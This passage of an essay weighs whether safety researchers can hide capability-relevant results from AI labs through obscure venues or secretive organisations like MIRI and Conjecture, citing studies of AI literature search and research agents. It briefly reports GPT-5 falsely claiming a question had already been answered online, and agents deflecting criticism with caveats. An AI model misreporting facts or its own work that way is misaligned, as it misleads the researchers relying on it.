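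The study covered only papers that were eventually cited, so it gives little evidence of how often obscure papers are rediscovered. Van Raan (2015), in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, recalls an earlier finding that a deeply neglected paper's chance of being noticed falls steeply over time. That would help an author keep work from labs, but safety researchers may never see the paper.

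Research also takes time to cross between fields. In *Citation delay in interdisciplinary knowledge exchange*, Rinia and colleagues (2001) found that work is generally cited later in other disciplines than in its own, using data that included nearly 800,000 references from British papers published in 1992. *Delayed citation impact of interdisciplinary research* covers 37 years of publications and finds that highly interdisciplinary papers took longer to reach their citation peak in nearly every discipline.

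Vocabulary seems to be part of the reason. Lucy, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Words as Gatekeepers*, measured jargon in 12 million abstracts from 293 subfields. They scored how strongly a word belongs to a field with the formula

log(P(word | field) / P(word)) / −log P(word, field)

which gives 1 for a perfect association and 0 for a word that is no more common in the field than elsewhere. They also scored separate meanings of the same word, since "power" means one thing to an electrical engineer and another to a mathematician. In some fields, papers with more jargon received more citations, and in others fewer. But jargon almost always went with less influence on other disciplines. This is only a correlation, and papers full of jargon may also have narrower subjects.

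Vilhena and colleagues proposed a related measure that estimates how much of a field's vocabulary a reader lacks. As *Delineating Knowledge Domains in the Scientific Literature Using Visual Information* (2019) explains, the measure divides the bits needed to encode the field's words efficiently by the bits needed with a code designed for the reader's field. If a field uses four terms equally often, its own code needs 2 bits per term. If each term makes up only one in 64 words in the reader's field, that field's code needs 6 bits, and communication is a third as efficient.

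None of these studies measured use by companies. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) came closer by comparing how long it took for 852,919 papers to be cited by other papers and by patents. The two delays were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.09. Inventors may therefore already be using a paper that academics have overlooked for years, so an author cannot judge how well a result is hidden from labs by counting its academic citations.

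War and politics have created stronger barriers. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, studied the First World War and the boycott of German and Austrian scientists that followed. After 1914, scientists cited recent foreign research less. Those who had depended on it published fewer papers in leading journals and introduced fewer new terms that later appeared in patents. So a barrier as large as one caused by a world war can slow practical inventions as well as academic work.

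Barriers to ideas can also fall quickly when people want the ideas. *Book Translations as Idea Flows* (Abramitzky and Sin, 2014) uses records of 800,000 translated books to study how the collapse of Communism in Eastern Europe affected translation. After the collapse, translations from Western languages into those of the former Communist countries increased fivefold and soon approached Western levels.

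### Rotary position embeddings

The history of RoPE, or rotary position embeddings, shows how little a language barrier can achieve on its own. Jianlin Su described the method on his Chinese-language blog in March 2021. It gives a language model information about word order by treating the numbers that represent a word as pairs of coordinates and rotating each pair by an angle that depends on the word's position. When the model compares a word at position m with one at position n, the score is

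(Rₘq) · (Rₙk) = q · (Rₙ₋ₘk)

where q and k represent the two words and R is the rotation. Only the distance between the words affects the rotation that remains, so positions 5 and 8 give the same result as positions 105 and 108.

In April, Su and colleagues posted an English paper on RoPE, and EleutherAI, a group of volunteers building open language models, published an English explanation with code and its own experiments. EleutherAI noted that RoPE was already popular among some Chinese researchers. By June it had released GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights that used RoPE. Google's PaLM, released in April 2022, and Meta's LLaMA, released in February 2023, also used it.

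Writing the blog in Chinese only made the method harder to find. Engineers who found it could read the equations without knowing Chinese and implement them in a few lines of code. Su also wanted people to use it. Like the other cases of uptake, this one is on record because the idea succeeded.

### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory stayed obscure for far longer, because it was hard to understand and harder to apply. The mathematician Daniel Murfet explains the problem it addresses in AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024). The usual theorems about how statistical models learn assume that different parameter settings produce different models. Neural networks violate this. Even a model as simple as

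y = a · b · x

makes the same predictions with a = 2 and b = 3 as with a = 1 and b = 6.

Sumio Watanabe, a Japanese mathematician, used algebraic geometry to extend the theory to such models. A Bayesian learner (one that updates the probability of each possible model as data arrive) prefers regions of parameter space with a low value of

F ≈ nL + λ log n

where n is the number of examples, L is the average error and λ, the learning coefficient, measures the effective complexity of the model. In ordinary statistics, λ is half the number of parameters, which would be 1 for the example above. If the true answer is always zero, Watanabe's theory gives ½. A network with billions of parameters can therefore behave like a much simpler model. Knowing when it does could help people predict what a network will learn, whether they want to make it safer or cheaper.

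Watanabe published the central results around 2000 and a book on them in 2009, but few people outside mathematical statistics and learning theory used the results. Alignment researchers began working seriously on the theory in 2022 and 2023. According to *Announcing Timaeus*, planning for the organisation began in June 2023, and it started with a $142,000 grant. *Timaeus in 2024* reports that the group had scaled its main techniques to models with billions of parameters. Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus later announced a new organisation with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, which aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

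This is the best case for the strategy, since roughly two decades passed before anyone applied the theory to large networks. But safety researchers had to wait as long as the labs did. Timaeus then did much of the work of making the theory usable for safety research, through seminars, workshops and experiments, and labs can learn from the published results too. In *Announcing Timaeus*, the founders acknowledged that recruiting more scientists could speed up capabilities. They replied that scientists were already becoming interested in AI risk, and that the open questions were when they would start contributing and what they would work on.

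### How AI searches the literature

The mathematician Paul Erdős scattered more than a thousand problems through his papers and letters. Thomas Bloom, another mathematician, collects them on a website, where "open" often means only that nobody has reported a solution. In October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University thought problem 339 looked too easy to be open, so he gave it to ChatGPT, which found a published solution (Scientific American, *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*).

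Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, then had GPT-5 search for solutions to every problem marked as open on the site. They gave it a link or screenshot and the same instruction each time. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports that GPT-5 found existing solutions to ten problems and notable partial progress on ten more.

GPT-5 overcame several of the barriers that an author might use. It found the solution to Erdős problem 515 in a paper that covered a more general class of functions and mentioned neither Erdős nor the problem. The answer depended on a technical definition, and GPT-5 pointed out the passages that clarified it. The solution to problem 1043 was a brief comment between two theorems, which even a published review of the paper had left out. Most of the proof was in an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained. Specialist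 vocabulary, an unhelpful title and a foreign language are therefore much weaker obstacles to finding and understanding a result than they once were.

Another experiment in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* is closer to what a lab would need. Nikita Zhivotovskiy and colleagues had proved that a small set of points can approximate any convex set of a certain kind. Every point in the convex set is at most 32 times larger, in each coordinate, than one of the chosen points. They had not published the theorem and wanted to know where else it might apply. After eight minutes, GPT-5 connected it with approximate Pareto sets, which researchers use to choose between conflicting goals such as cost and speed. The mathematicians used this connection to extend their theorem. An engineer could similarly ask what a theorem in statistics implies for training networks.

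Google DeepMind tried a broader search in December 2025. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, gave a research agent called Aletheia all 700 Erdős problems then marked as open. It returned 212 answers that it considered potentially correct, and the mathematicians were able to grade 200 of them:

| Grade | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
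| Correct only for a reading of the problem that Erdős did not intend | 50 |
| Correct and meaningful | 13 |

Eight of the 13 meaningful answers were already in the literature. Aletheia had pointed to five of them and had worked out the other three before anyone noticed the published versions. Feng and colleagues concluded that the 13 problems had stayed open "through obscurity rather than difficulty". The study shows that AI can find very obscure results, but not what share of them it finds, because nobody knows how many published solutions to the remaining 687 problems Aletheia missed.

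AI models still make errors of understanding. Aletheia often confused different meanings of the same technical term because nobody had told it which conventions Bloom's site used. When two computer scientists asked GPT-5 a question about codes, it falsely claimed that one of them had already posted the question on an internet forum and received an answer. For Feng and colleagues, checking whether a solution already existed took longer than any other step. A lab can check an idea about training more easily because it can try the idea out.

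Feng and colleagues also warn that a model may reproduce an idea from its training data without identifying, or being able to identify, the idea's source. A lab could therefore use a result from an obscure statistics paper that none of its staff have read.

By mid-2026, models could also apply tools from one field to problems in a distant one. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May, using algebraic number theory that nobody had successfully applied to it. A DeepMind agent solved nine other problems for a few hundred dollars each. The unit distance result involved both understanding the number theory and converting it into a proof, which suggests that AI is making conversion easier too, at least in mathematics.

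### Agents that reproduce papers

Turning an idea into a working method for training networks takes software and experiments. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding et al., 2026) tested how well AI agents can do this with 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Each agent had to reproduce one central result of a paper, using the paper and whatever its authors had released. The best agent for each level of release reproduced 41% of papers with code, data and trained weights, 27% of those without the weights, and 15% of those without the code.

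Withholding code therefore still makes conversion considerably harder. But Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their price, so frontier labs have better agents than those in the test. Human engineers also do better than the tested agents. In an earlier project that Salunkhe and colleagues cite, people reproduced 162 of 255 papers without using the original code. Cost is not much of an obstacle for a lab either. The average run cost about $12. Only 13 of 132 attempts without code succeeded, so if those runs cost the same as the average, each success would cost about $120.

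The agents rarely ran out of computing time, and failed attempts used only 29% of their allowance on average. The most common mistake was writing the whole method without checking any part of it against numbers in the paper. Other agents ran the wrong experiment or never produced a measurement. These results suggest that leaving out a worked application hinders agents more than leaving out the code, because it also removes the numbers they could check their work against.

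Training can reduce such mistakes. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained an agent called Faraday to recreate missing graphs from papers within an hour. Faraday had to infer the many details that papers leave out and design smaller experiments that still tested the same claims. Faraday, a small model that directed a much larger one to write code, outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of machine learning tasks, and on 60% of tasks from other sciences that it had not trained on. However, the researchers chose well-known papers, which are easier to understand than an obscure theorem.

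Agents have more trouble when nobody has specified the experiment. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. The agents did all the engineering without human help. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. The researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way on one of the questions.

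A theorem with no stated use in AI poses a similar problem, because somebody has to think of an application and a fair test before the engineering can begin. This is probably the part of the translation work that has shrunk least. But two case studies are weak evidence for relying on this difficulty, and a lab can have its own researchers choose the experiment and leave the rest to agents.

### Choosing the field

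Publishing in mathematics is becoming a poor way to keep work from AI labs, because labs search mathematics papers and now also hire mathematicians, who already know the field's vocabulary. Sawhney has taken leave from Columbia to work at OpenAI, and Jacob Tsimerman announced a move there on the day he received the Fields Medal in July 2026.

Neuroscience has a similar weakness as a place to publish. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* recounts how neuroscientists and psychologists helped invent the first artificial neural networks. Byrnes regards theoretical neuroscience as the most hazardous AI research under way. Its models do nothing impressive yet, but each may help explain the brain, and the pioneers he worries about already read the field's papers. Fewer engineers probably read economics and philosophy, but most results in those fields need little protection because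 they would do little to make training cheaper.

### The cost to safety researchers

Kosoy's objection to obscurity applies here too, because safety researchers also have to find, understand and convert the result. This may be harder for them than for a lab, which has more engineers, computing power and AI agents.

Suppose that a machine learning paper would reach both groups' working systems in eight months before AI search, and in four months after it. Publishing in another field might give these delays, in months. All the numbers are invented:

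| | Find | Understand | Convert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab, before AI search | 36 | 6 | 12 | 54 |
| Safety researchers, before AI search | 30 | 9 | 9 | 48 |
| Lab, after AI search | 2 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| Safety researchers, after AI search | 3 | 1 | 6 | 10 |

Over ten years, if a month of safety use is worth s and a month of lab use does harm h, the value of publishing is

s(120 − S) − h(120 − L)

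where S and L are the total delays for safety researchers and the lab. Staying silent for the whole ten years is worth zero.

Before AI search, publishing in the other field is the best of the three options only when the harm and benefit are nearly equal, with h between 0.87 and 1.09 times s. Below that range a machine learning paper is better, and above it silence is better. After AI search, publishing in the other field is never the best option. It beats a machine learning paper only if h is more than 1.2 times s, and silence is better than both in that case.

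The author can improve the result by sending the paper to a few safety researchers and explaining it to them. Before AI search, if this cuts the researchers' delay to 11 months, they lead the lab by 43 months, and the strategy is best when h is between 0.07 and 1.65 times s. After AI search, if it cuts their delay to seven months, they lead by only two months, and the range shrinks to 0.60 to 1.02 times s. Most of the value comes from the private explanation, which carries the usual risk that somebody will pass it on.

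The example assumes that AI helps both groups find the paper. If labs still took 24 months to find it while safety researchers took three, the strategy would work without any private help when h is between 0.22 and 1.24 times s. To test whether AI would help labs find the paper, a researcher could describe the engineering problem to a current model, without mentioning the result, and check whether it suggests the host field or one of its papers. The researcher would need to do this in a private setting with data retention turned off. Even if the model finds nothing, the labs' unreleased models might.

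### Careers and expert review

If a paper takes years to reach AI labs, employers are slow to notice it too. Ke and colleagues note that committees use citations when deciding on hiring, promotion and funding, and often count only the first few years. Jargon can make this worse. *Personalized Jargon Identification for Enhanced Interdisciplinary Communication* (2023) cites a finding by Martínez and Mammola that papers with more jargon generally receive fewer citations. A researcher who wants a machine learning job may have to explain several years of papers that nobody on the hiring committee has read. This is less of a problem for someone who has a doctorate outside machine learning and is happy to build a career in the host field.

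Writing for a new field also takes time. When David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside academia why they did not publish in machine learning venues, one answer was that they did not know how to write such papers. According to Transformer, others were too busy or already worked with everyone they wanted to reach. To publish in a statistics or neuroscience journal, researchers have to learn different conventions and older literature, and reviewers may take a year or more.

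An author who publishes in another field gets criticism from people who know the subject. Researchers in natural language processing have complained that newcomers to interpretability keep reinventing existing methods. Another group compared studies of scheming by AI systems with research in the 1970s on whether apes could learn language, in which scientists read too much into the apes' behavior. A psychologist who knows that history might catch the same mistake sooner than an AI researcher would.

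Machine learning conferences are an unreliable substitute for peer review in another field. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Reviewers in other fields may be just as inconsistent, but they are more likely to recognise an old theorem under a new name.

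Researchers can also get this criticism without publishing. Byrnes emails neuroscientists before he posts about their work, and sometimes asks them questions about their papers. One author told him that he might be the first person, apart from close collaborators and referees, to read a paper in detail.

Journal review can also undo the protection. A referee may ask what the theorem is for, request an example, or require the author to release code, and meeting any of these requests makes the result easier to understand or convert. The author should decide before submitting which requests to refuse, and withdraw the paper if the editor insists on them.

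## Working inside a security-minded organisation

Explaining a result privately to a few safety researchers helps them use it sooner, but any of them may pass it on. An organisation with secrecy rules reduces that risk by having its staff agree to the rules before they hear any results. In such an organisation, the inventor of the measurement from the opening example could describe it in full to a colleague who knows how labs train models, and get help testing it on a larger network. The organisation would decide whether to release it using a procedure set before anyone had a stake in the answer, and the inventor's salary would not depend on publishing a paper.

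An informal closed network offers some of this, but its members work for different employers, and nobody can discipline a member who breaks a promise. An organisation can also spread the cost of good security over many projects. Resolution, the alignment nonprofit that Timaeus researchers helped to found in 2026, expects good security to matter more as labs restrict access to their newest models, which they may refuse to share with outsiders who cannot protect them.

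In exchange, the researcher gives up some control. Colleagues may release a result the researcher would have kept private, or hold back one the researcher wanted to publish. How often this happens depends on the rules, and two organisations have described theirs in detail.

### Why MIRI stopped publishing by default

In November 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then led by Nate Soares, made most of its research nondisclosed by default. It would usually release a result only if someone expected a specific benefit for safety. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* described MIRI as the first prominent organisation of its kind to stop publishing all its findings openly.

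A year earlier, MIRI had begun looking for new foundations for AI that would be easier to understand and aim than neural networks. Soares called the purpose of this work "deconfusion", by which he meant learning to think about a subject without constantly lapsing into nonsense. He thought people's ideas about aiming an AI at a goal were still as muddled as a ten-year-old's ideas about infinity.

MIRI could not tell in advance whether clearer ideas would also make AI more capable, so Soares considered both possibilities. MIRI's results might resemble interval arithmetic, in which a computer works with a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number, so the user knows how large the rounding error could be. This makes a calculation more trustworthy but no faster, and if MIRI's results were like that, it should spread them as widely as possible. But they might instead resemble probability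 theory, which cannot sort pictures of cats from other pictures on its own but was central to the discovery of machine learning. It might take years to find out whether a theory of how to aim an AI could have similar consequences, so Soares wanted long delays before release.

He accepted that this danger would be smaller if existing methods were about to produce human-level AI, since new theory would then come too late to affect capabilities much. But MIRI's staff disagreed about how soon that would happen, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if it happened soon.

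Another reason was that openness inhibited the researchers' own thinking. Many noticed that they shied away from an idea until they had checked whether it could help capabilities, and checking took so much effort that they usually hadn't done it. MIRI tried retreats and dedicated rooms where everybody understood that nothing would be shared outside without a long and irritating approval process. Researchers reported that they thought more freely and brainstormed further there. The policy let them have ideas and discuss them with colleagues, and worry about the danger only before telling outsiders.

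The evidence for this benefit is the researchers' own impressions, and they may have been responding to something other than secrecy. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) attributes much of the energy of small research retreats to their novelty and limited length. A retreat would have both even if its participants published everything afterwards.

Soares also thought outsiders would lose little. Practitioners did not use logical induction, MIRI's method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, and readers of MIRI's papers often misunderstood why MIRI did the work. He compared its unfinished ideas to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who discovered a great deal about electromagnetism but could not put it into equations. Most scientists could ignore the notebooks and wait until James Clerk Maxwell reduced them to a few lines of mathematics.

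The comparison also supports the opposite conclusion. In Soares's account, Maxwell found the mathematics by reading Faraday. If Faraday had shown his notes only to colleagues in his own laboratory, Maxwell would have had to work there to read them. Likewise, an organisation that keeps its early ideas private needs to have already hired the people who can finish them.

### The costs MIRI expected, and an exception

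MIRI expected to have more trouble attracting and assessing new researchers, getting feedback from scientists elsewhere, and raising money from donors who could not see its work. It also expected to do less to speed up other people's research, and to find secrecy a social and practical nuisance. Soares called these drawbacks substantial and said they were why MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier, but by 2018 it had more money and less interest in outreach.

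MIRI planned to work hard only on the recruiting problem. It helped run four-and-a-half-day workshops where computer scientists could discuss AI risk and MIRI could get to know potential staff. The secrecy still made conversations awkward. In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, Shlegeris, who was conducting most of MIRI's technical interviews for engineers, invited questions from the public but warned that he could not answer many questions about his own research. Applicants would have had to judge the job largely by the people and MIRI's older work.

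*On MIRI's new research directions*, a response to the announcement, calls secrecy a very bad strategy for building a field but a sensible one for an organisation that wants only to make research progress.

Researchers could negotiate exceptions. When Evan Hubinger joined MIRI in 2019, he and the organisation agreed that his alignment work would be public by default. He explained in *What I'll be doing at MIRI* that he wanted to collaborate with both safety researchers and the wider machine learning community. He would still review each result for possible harm before publishing it. One commenter on the announcement thought that bureaucracy should not stop a research programme from publishing if everyone on it considered that obviously safe. The commenter also warned that people whose careers reward publication are too quick to judge work "obviously safe", and saw the policy as a way to remove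 that pressure rather than overrule the researchers.

### What became of MIRI's research

In December 2019 MIRI reported steady progress on the new research but disappointing concrete results. A year later, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", because neither he nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, whether the problem was too hard, or whether the underlying theory was wrong. MIRI gave up partly because the work was moving too slowly, although it had expected secrecy to make its research significantly faster.

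This does not show that secrecy slowed the project down, because ambitious research often fails and nobody ran the same project in the open for comparison. But secrecy made the failure less useful to other people. MIRI described the project's aims but not which approaches the researchers had tried or where each one failed. Somebody with a similar idea could therefore repeat their mistakes, and an outside critic could not help Soares decide between his three explanations.

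When MIRI adopted the policy, Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, told Axios that it would at least generate data about the consequences. There is little such data, because most of the consequences were not publicly visible.

MIRI kept the policy after the project failed. In late 2020, most of its other research was also nondisclosed by default, and it warned that its public work was not representative of the whole. Its published work that year included Scott Garrabrant's new way of describing agents and Vanessa Kosoy's theory of how to reason when every hypothesis under consideration may be wrong.

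MIRI's accounts show little sign of the expected shortage of money. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy alone gave it $4.38 million in 2020. MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024, and it held no formal fundraiser between 2019 and 2025. It might have raised more if it had published more. But a few large funders were enough to support it, and large funders are better placed than small donors to ask for a private explanation.

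MIRI later moved away from the kind of research the policy had protected. In an end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) said that it had begun scaling back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021 and turned towards public awareness and governance in 2023. It had concluded that alignment research was going far too slowly at MIRI and everywhere else. In its June 2024 newsletter, MIRI announced that its agent foundations team, which worked on its older mathematical questions, would leave and continue as independent researchers.

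By December 2025, MIRI had about seven people working on communications, a team developing an international agreement to halt the race to superintelligence, and "a small amount" of in-house alignment research, according to its fundraising appeal (MIRI, 2025). MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) introduces AI StopWatch, where its writers comment on AI news as it happens. Neither the 2024 update nor the 2025 appeal mentions the nondisclosure policy. Whether or not the policy is still formally in force, it would have much less to cover at an organisation that mostly writes for the public.

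Some of MIRI's former researchers have since regrouped at Resolution, which by default publishes openly and quickly after reviewing whether a result could also be used for harm. Garrabrant and Abram Demski are two of the five members of its new agent foundations team. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, a third member, Gillen, wrote that he had worried about joining because Resolution wants to automate alignment research, and work on automation could improve AI in general. His best guess was that this work would only make good use of existing AI systems. He added that the team was not endorsing everything else at Resolution by joining. A researcher considering an organisation's publication rules may therefore also need to ask what its other teams are working on.

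### Conjecture's rules, step by step

Conjecture's more detailed 2022 policy covers only information that could speed up the arrival of highly capable AI, and explicitly excludes anything that would merely embarrass the company. Its list of presumed hazards includes the fact that Conjecture has used a published technique to train networks faster.

A project passes through these steps:

1. Before work starts, the project leader and a company-wide "infohazard coordinator" discuss what the project covers, what already exists in writing, who knows about it and who should know. Anyone can ask for a project to start as secret, and the coordinator has to justify a refusal. New work that could conceivably advance capabilities should start as secret.
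2. They choose a level. Only specific individuals may know about a secret project. A private project is open to certain groups, such as everyone at Conjecture or another alignment organisation. Anybody may know about a public one.
3. For a secret or private project, they write an access document that records who knows and which details members may discuss more widely. They also move the files to a place that only those people can open.
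4. A member who wants to tell somebody new about a secret first asks the project leader, then gives everyone on the list a chance to object. The coordinator settles any disagreement, and can veto a choice that everyone else supports.
5. Turning a secret project into a private one requires the agreement of every member and the coordinator. Making private information public requires the agreement of every member and a strong majority of trusted people outside the company.
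6. Anyone who leaks on purpose, including a senior executive, loses their job immediately.

Under the fifth step, the most cautious member of a team decides whether to release a result. This reverses the unilateralist's curse, in which the least cautious person decides. Suppose five members judge a result independently, and each is right 84% of the time, as in the earlier bell-curve example. All five would approve a harmful release about once in 10,000 cases, but they would all approve a beneficial release only 42% of the time, even before the outsiders voted. If the members talked first, their mistakes would become more alike and both figures would rise.

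When Conjecture published the policy, it was still recruiting the outsiders and was considering Yudkowsky, Christiano, Hubinger and Wentworth, among others. They would be a useful check because Connor Leahy, the company's chief executive, was both the coordinator and the person who decided whether a leak was deliberate. Members of the project could see how he reached his decision. If he was accused, his deputy would judge the case, and Conjecture might bring in outsiders. Conjecture promised leniency for honest mistakes, particularly in the policy's first months.

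Employees and interns signed nondisclosure agreements that restated the rules. They were also supposed to discuss secrets aloud where possible, because written messages leave copies and shared documents may keep old versions. They were advised not to share them with romantic partners, because everyone on the project would then have to trust everyone else's partner.

Some of Conjecture's rules would have prevented useful conversations. If an outsider at an informal gathering described an exciting idea close to a secret project, an employee could listen but not exchange ideas about it, even if they might never get another chance. Under the policy, delaying such conversations was part of the protection.

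Employees were also supposed to conceal how many secret projects existed and who worked on them from anyone who didn't need to know. MIRI had a similar rule that researchers were not to ask each other what they were working on. A critic objected that this rule protected almost nothing, because a competitor gains very little from knowing which researchers have secrets and would do better to read published papers. The rule may still prevent follow-up questions that are harder to deflect.

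Conjecture recognised that secrecy could be lonely. Most of its staff were young, many were immigrants, and they socialised largely with colleagues, often by talking about work. It also saw loneliness as a security problem, since an isolated or stressed person is more likely to tell somebody a secret. It considered giving people some non-secret work as well, or letting a trusted friend know the outline of a project so that they could offer support, but did not promise to do either.

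### Thirty people and one secret

Conjecture restricted secrets even among its own staff because of a simple calculation. If each of n people has a probability q of keeping all the company's secrets, the probability that everyone does is

qⁿ

The column for 30 people gives Conjecture's figures, and the column for five applies the same formula to a small project:

| Each person's chance of keeping every secret | All 5 do | All 30 do |
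|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 74% |
| 95% | 77% | 21% |
| 90% | 59% | 4% |

The formula assumes that people behave independently, but in a real company they copy each other's habits. If each person had a 95% chance of keeping the secrets, and everyone were careful or careless together, the chance that all 30 kept them would also be 95%, not 21%. Most companies are probably somewhere in between. But the formula also leaves out the risk that one badly configured folder could expose a project even if every employee is discreet.

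The chance of a leak also depends on how long the secret has to last. If each person has a 99% chance of keeping it for one year, the chance that 30 people all keep it for five years is about 22%. The number of people who know will probably grow too. If six of the 30 leave each year and their replacements learn the secret, 60 people will have heard it after five years. Conjecture's access documents partly address this by separately listing people who have left a project but still know about it.

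A leak doesn't necessarily help a lab. An employee who tells a friend outside AI has broken the rules, but the friend is unlikely to use the information to train a network. The calculation is therefore a better guide to how often somebody will talk than to how often a lab will benefit. In the opening example, telling one engineer at a frontier lab about the measurement could do more harm than telling 20 people who have never trained a model.

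### What happened to Conjecture

Conjecture was a private company that had raised $25 million by December 2022, according to Longterm Wiki. Its website still offered a product and demonstrations in March 2026. According to Wikipedia, Connor Leahy led the company until 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to prevent human extinction from superintelligent AI. The policy named three people who could succeed him as coordinator, but it is unclear whether any of them did, or whether the policy remained in force.

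It is also unclear how well the policy worked. Conjecture wanted to keep even the number of secret projects from anyone who didn't need to know it, so outsiders cannot count the projects, the leaks or the results the company eventually released.

Outsiders could judge only the work that Conjecture published. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* calls that work low quality, criticises its unstated assumptions and selective evidence, and says the company set too low a bar for publishing. It also found little public information about Conjecture's next research direction. The secret work may have been better, but donors, investors and job applicants without access to it could not tell.

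### Secrecy at companies that build AI

Frontier labs use similar reasoning about dangerous information, but they also compete with one another. Anthropic has said that it doesn't consider any area of research automatically safe to publish. It weighs the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up capabilities, and has a formal review for difficult cases. OpenAI was still a nonprofit when MIRI announced its policy, and OpenAI's charter already predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its traditional publishing. OpenAI now reveals much less about its best models, which also makes them harder for competitors to copy.

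The organisations differ in what they do by default and in who controls a release:

| Organisation | Default | Who controls release |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, from 2018 | Results stay internal | MIRI, with exceptions agreed with researchers |
| Conjecture, from 2022 | Possible capabilities work starts as secret | Project members, the coordinator and trusted outsiders |
| Anthropic | A separate decision for each release | Anthropic, with formal review of difficult cases |
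| Resolution, from 2026 | Publication after a review for harmful uses | Resolution |

Suppose a lab lets an outside evaluator examine internal data on how much AI is speeding up its research. The evaluator publishes its conclusions, but the lab removes the most informative evidence from the report because it could help other developers move faster.

An independent researcher might give the same reason for withholding a cheaper way to train a network, but that would keep the method from every lab. This lab can still use whatever the missing evidence describes, while its competitors, outside scientists and the public go without the information. If the lab sells AI, a lead over its competitors is also worth money.

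The lab might still be right to remove the evidence, because publishing it could do real harm if it helped other companies build dangerous systems sooner. But withholding it also benefits the lab, and an outsider cannot separate these two effects without seeing the evidence. The evaluator can see it, and could warn the public if the lab's account was misleading. The public would still have to trust the evaluator's judgement on whatever the lab had removed.

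Secrecy therefore benefits different people at different organisations. At MIRI, it mainly gave researchers more freedom to think and shielded their unfinished work from criticism. At a company that sells AI, it also protects income. Joining a frontier lab is the least effective way to limit what labs take from a researcher's work, because at least one lab gets the results immediately. Joining may still suit someone who trusts that lab more than its rivals, or who needs its models to do the research.

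Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* suggests that researchers may no longer have to join a lab to get good pay and plenty of computing power. The grant guarantees $108 million, with another $52 million depending on hiring and computing needs. Resolution pays well above the norm for nonprofits and universities, but does not match the shares labs give their staff. It chose to remain independent partly so it could speak out more easily if it found that alignment was very hard. However, its initial funding comes from one funder, and it still depends on AI companies for the models it uses in its research.

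### Questions to ask before joining

A policy document may reveal little about how an organisation behaves under pressure, so candidates can learn more by asking about a specific case. A candidate could ask what would happen if they found a way to halve the cost of training a network in their first month. Who would know about it a year later, and who could overrule them if they wanted to publish it or keep it quiet? At Conjecture in 2022, a single member of the project could have blocked publication. At MIRI, somebody would have had to justify releasing it, unless the researcher had negotiated an exception before starting, as Hubinger did. If an interviewer cannot say who makes the decision, the chief executive probably makes it.

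Candidates should also ask to see the documents that employees sign when they leave. MIRI's June 2024 newsletter summarised a Vox report by Kelsey Piper on former OpenAI employees' nondisclosure agreements. The agreements barred them indefinitely from criticising the company, or even from admitting that they had signed one, and they risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI's executives later told former employees that they would not enforce the agreements.

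Conjecture's agreements, by contrast, restated rules that covered dangerous technical information but did not cover damage to the company's reputation. A researcher can reasonably promise to keep a training method secret for years, but a promise never to criticise an employer does not help keep that method from a lab. It would also stop the researcher from warning others if the employer began to misuse the method.

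The agreement should also state whether someone who leaves may continue the same research elsewhere. When MIRI lost confidence in its agent foundations team's work, the team was free to continue it as independent researchers. A researcher without that freedom could spend years on a problem and then have to abandon it because a former employer lost interest.

If the organisation sells AI, or plans to, the candidate should find out whether its product teams can use unreleased safety results. Inside OpenAI, for example, RLHF passed from safety researchers to product teams. Plans can also change. OpenAI was a nonprofit in 2018 and now sells some of the most capable models in the world. The candidate should also ask what would happen to the organisation's secrets if it launched a product, merged with another company or ran out of money.

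Finally, someone outside the organisation must be able to judge whether the work is good. An organisation that publishes nothing may have found something dangerous, found nothing, or persuaded itself that ordinary ideas are exciting secrets. Donors will attract frauds if they support every group that claims to have important secrets, but refusing to support any will push honest researchers to reveal hazards in return for money. A few independent experts could read the secret work and tell donors whether it deserves support. They should be free to publish an unfavourable conclusion, even if they have to leave out the evidence.

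A researcher's next employer will have the same difficulty judging work it cannot see. Before starting, the researcher can ask for a written list of what they may show when applying for other jobs, and for the name of a senior person who will read their secret work and be allowed to discuss its quality. Without these, they could have little to show for years of productive work.

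## Taking a fellowship or independent grant

A researcher on a grant or fellowship has no permanent employer to set rules about secrecy, but often has only a few months to produce work that will win the next position. How much they can keep private depends on the funder and what it expects in return.

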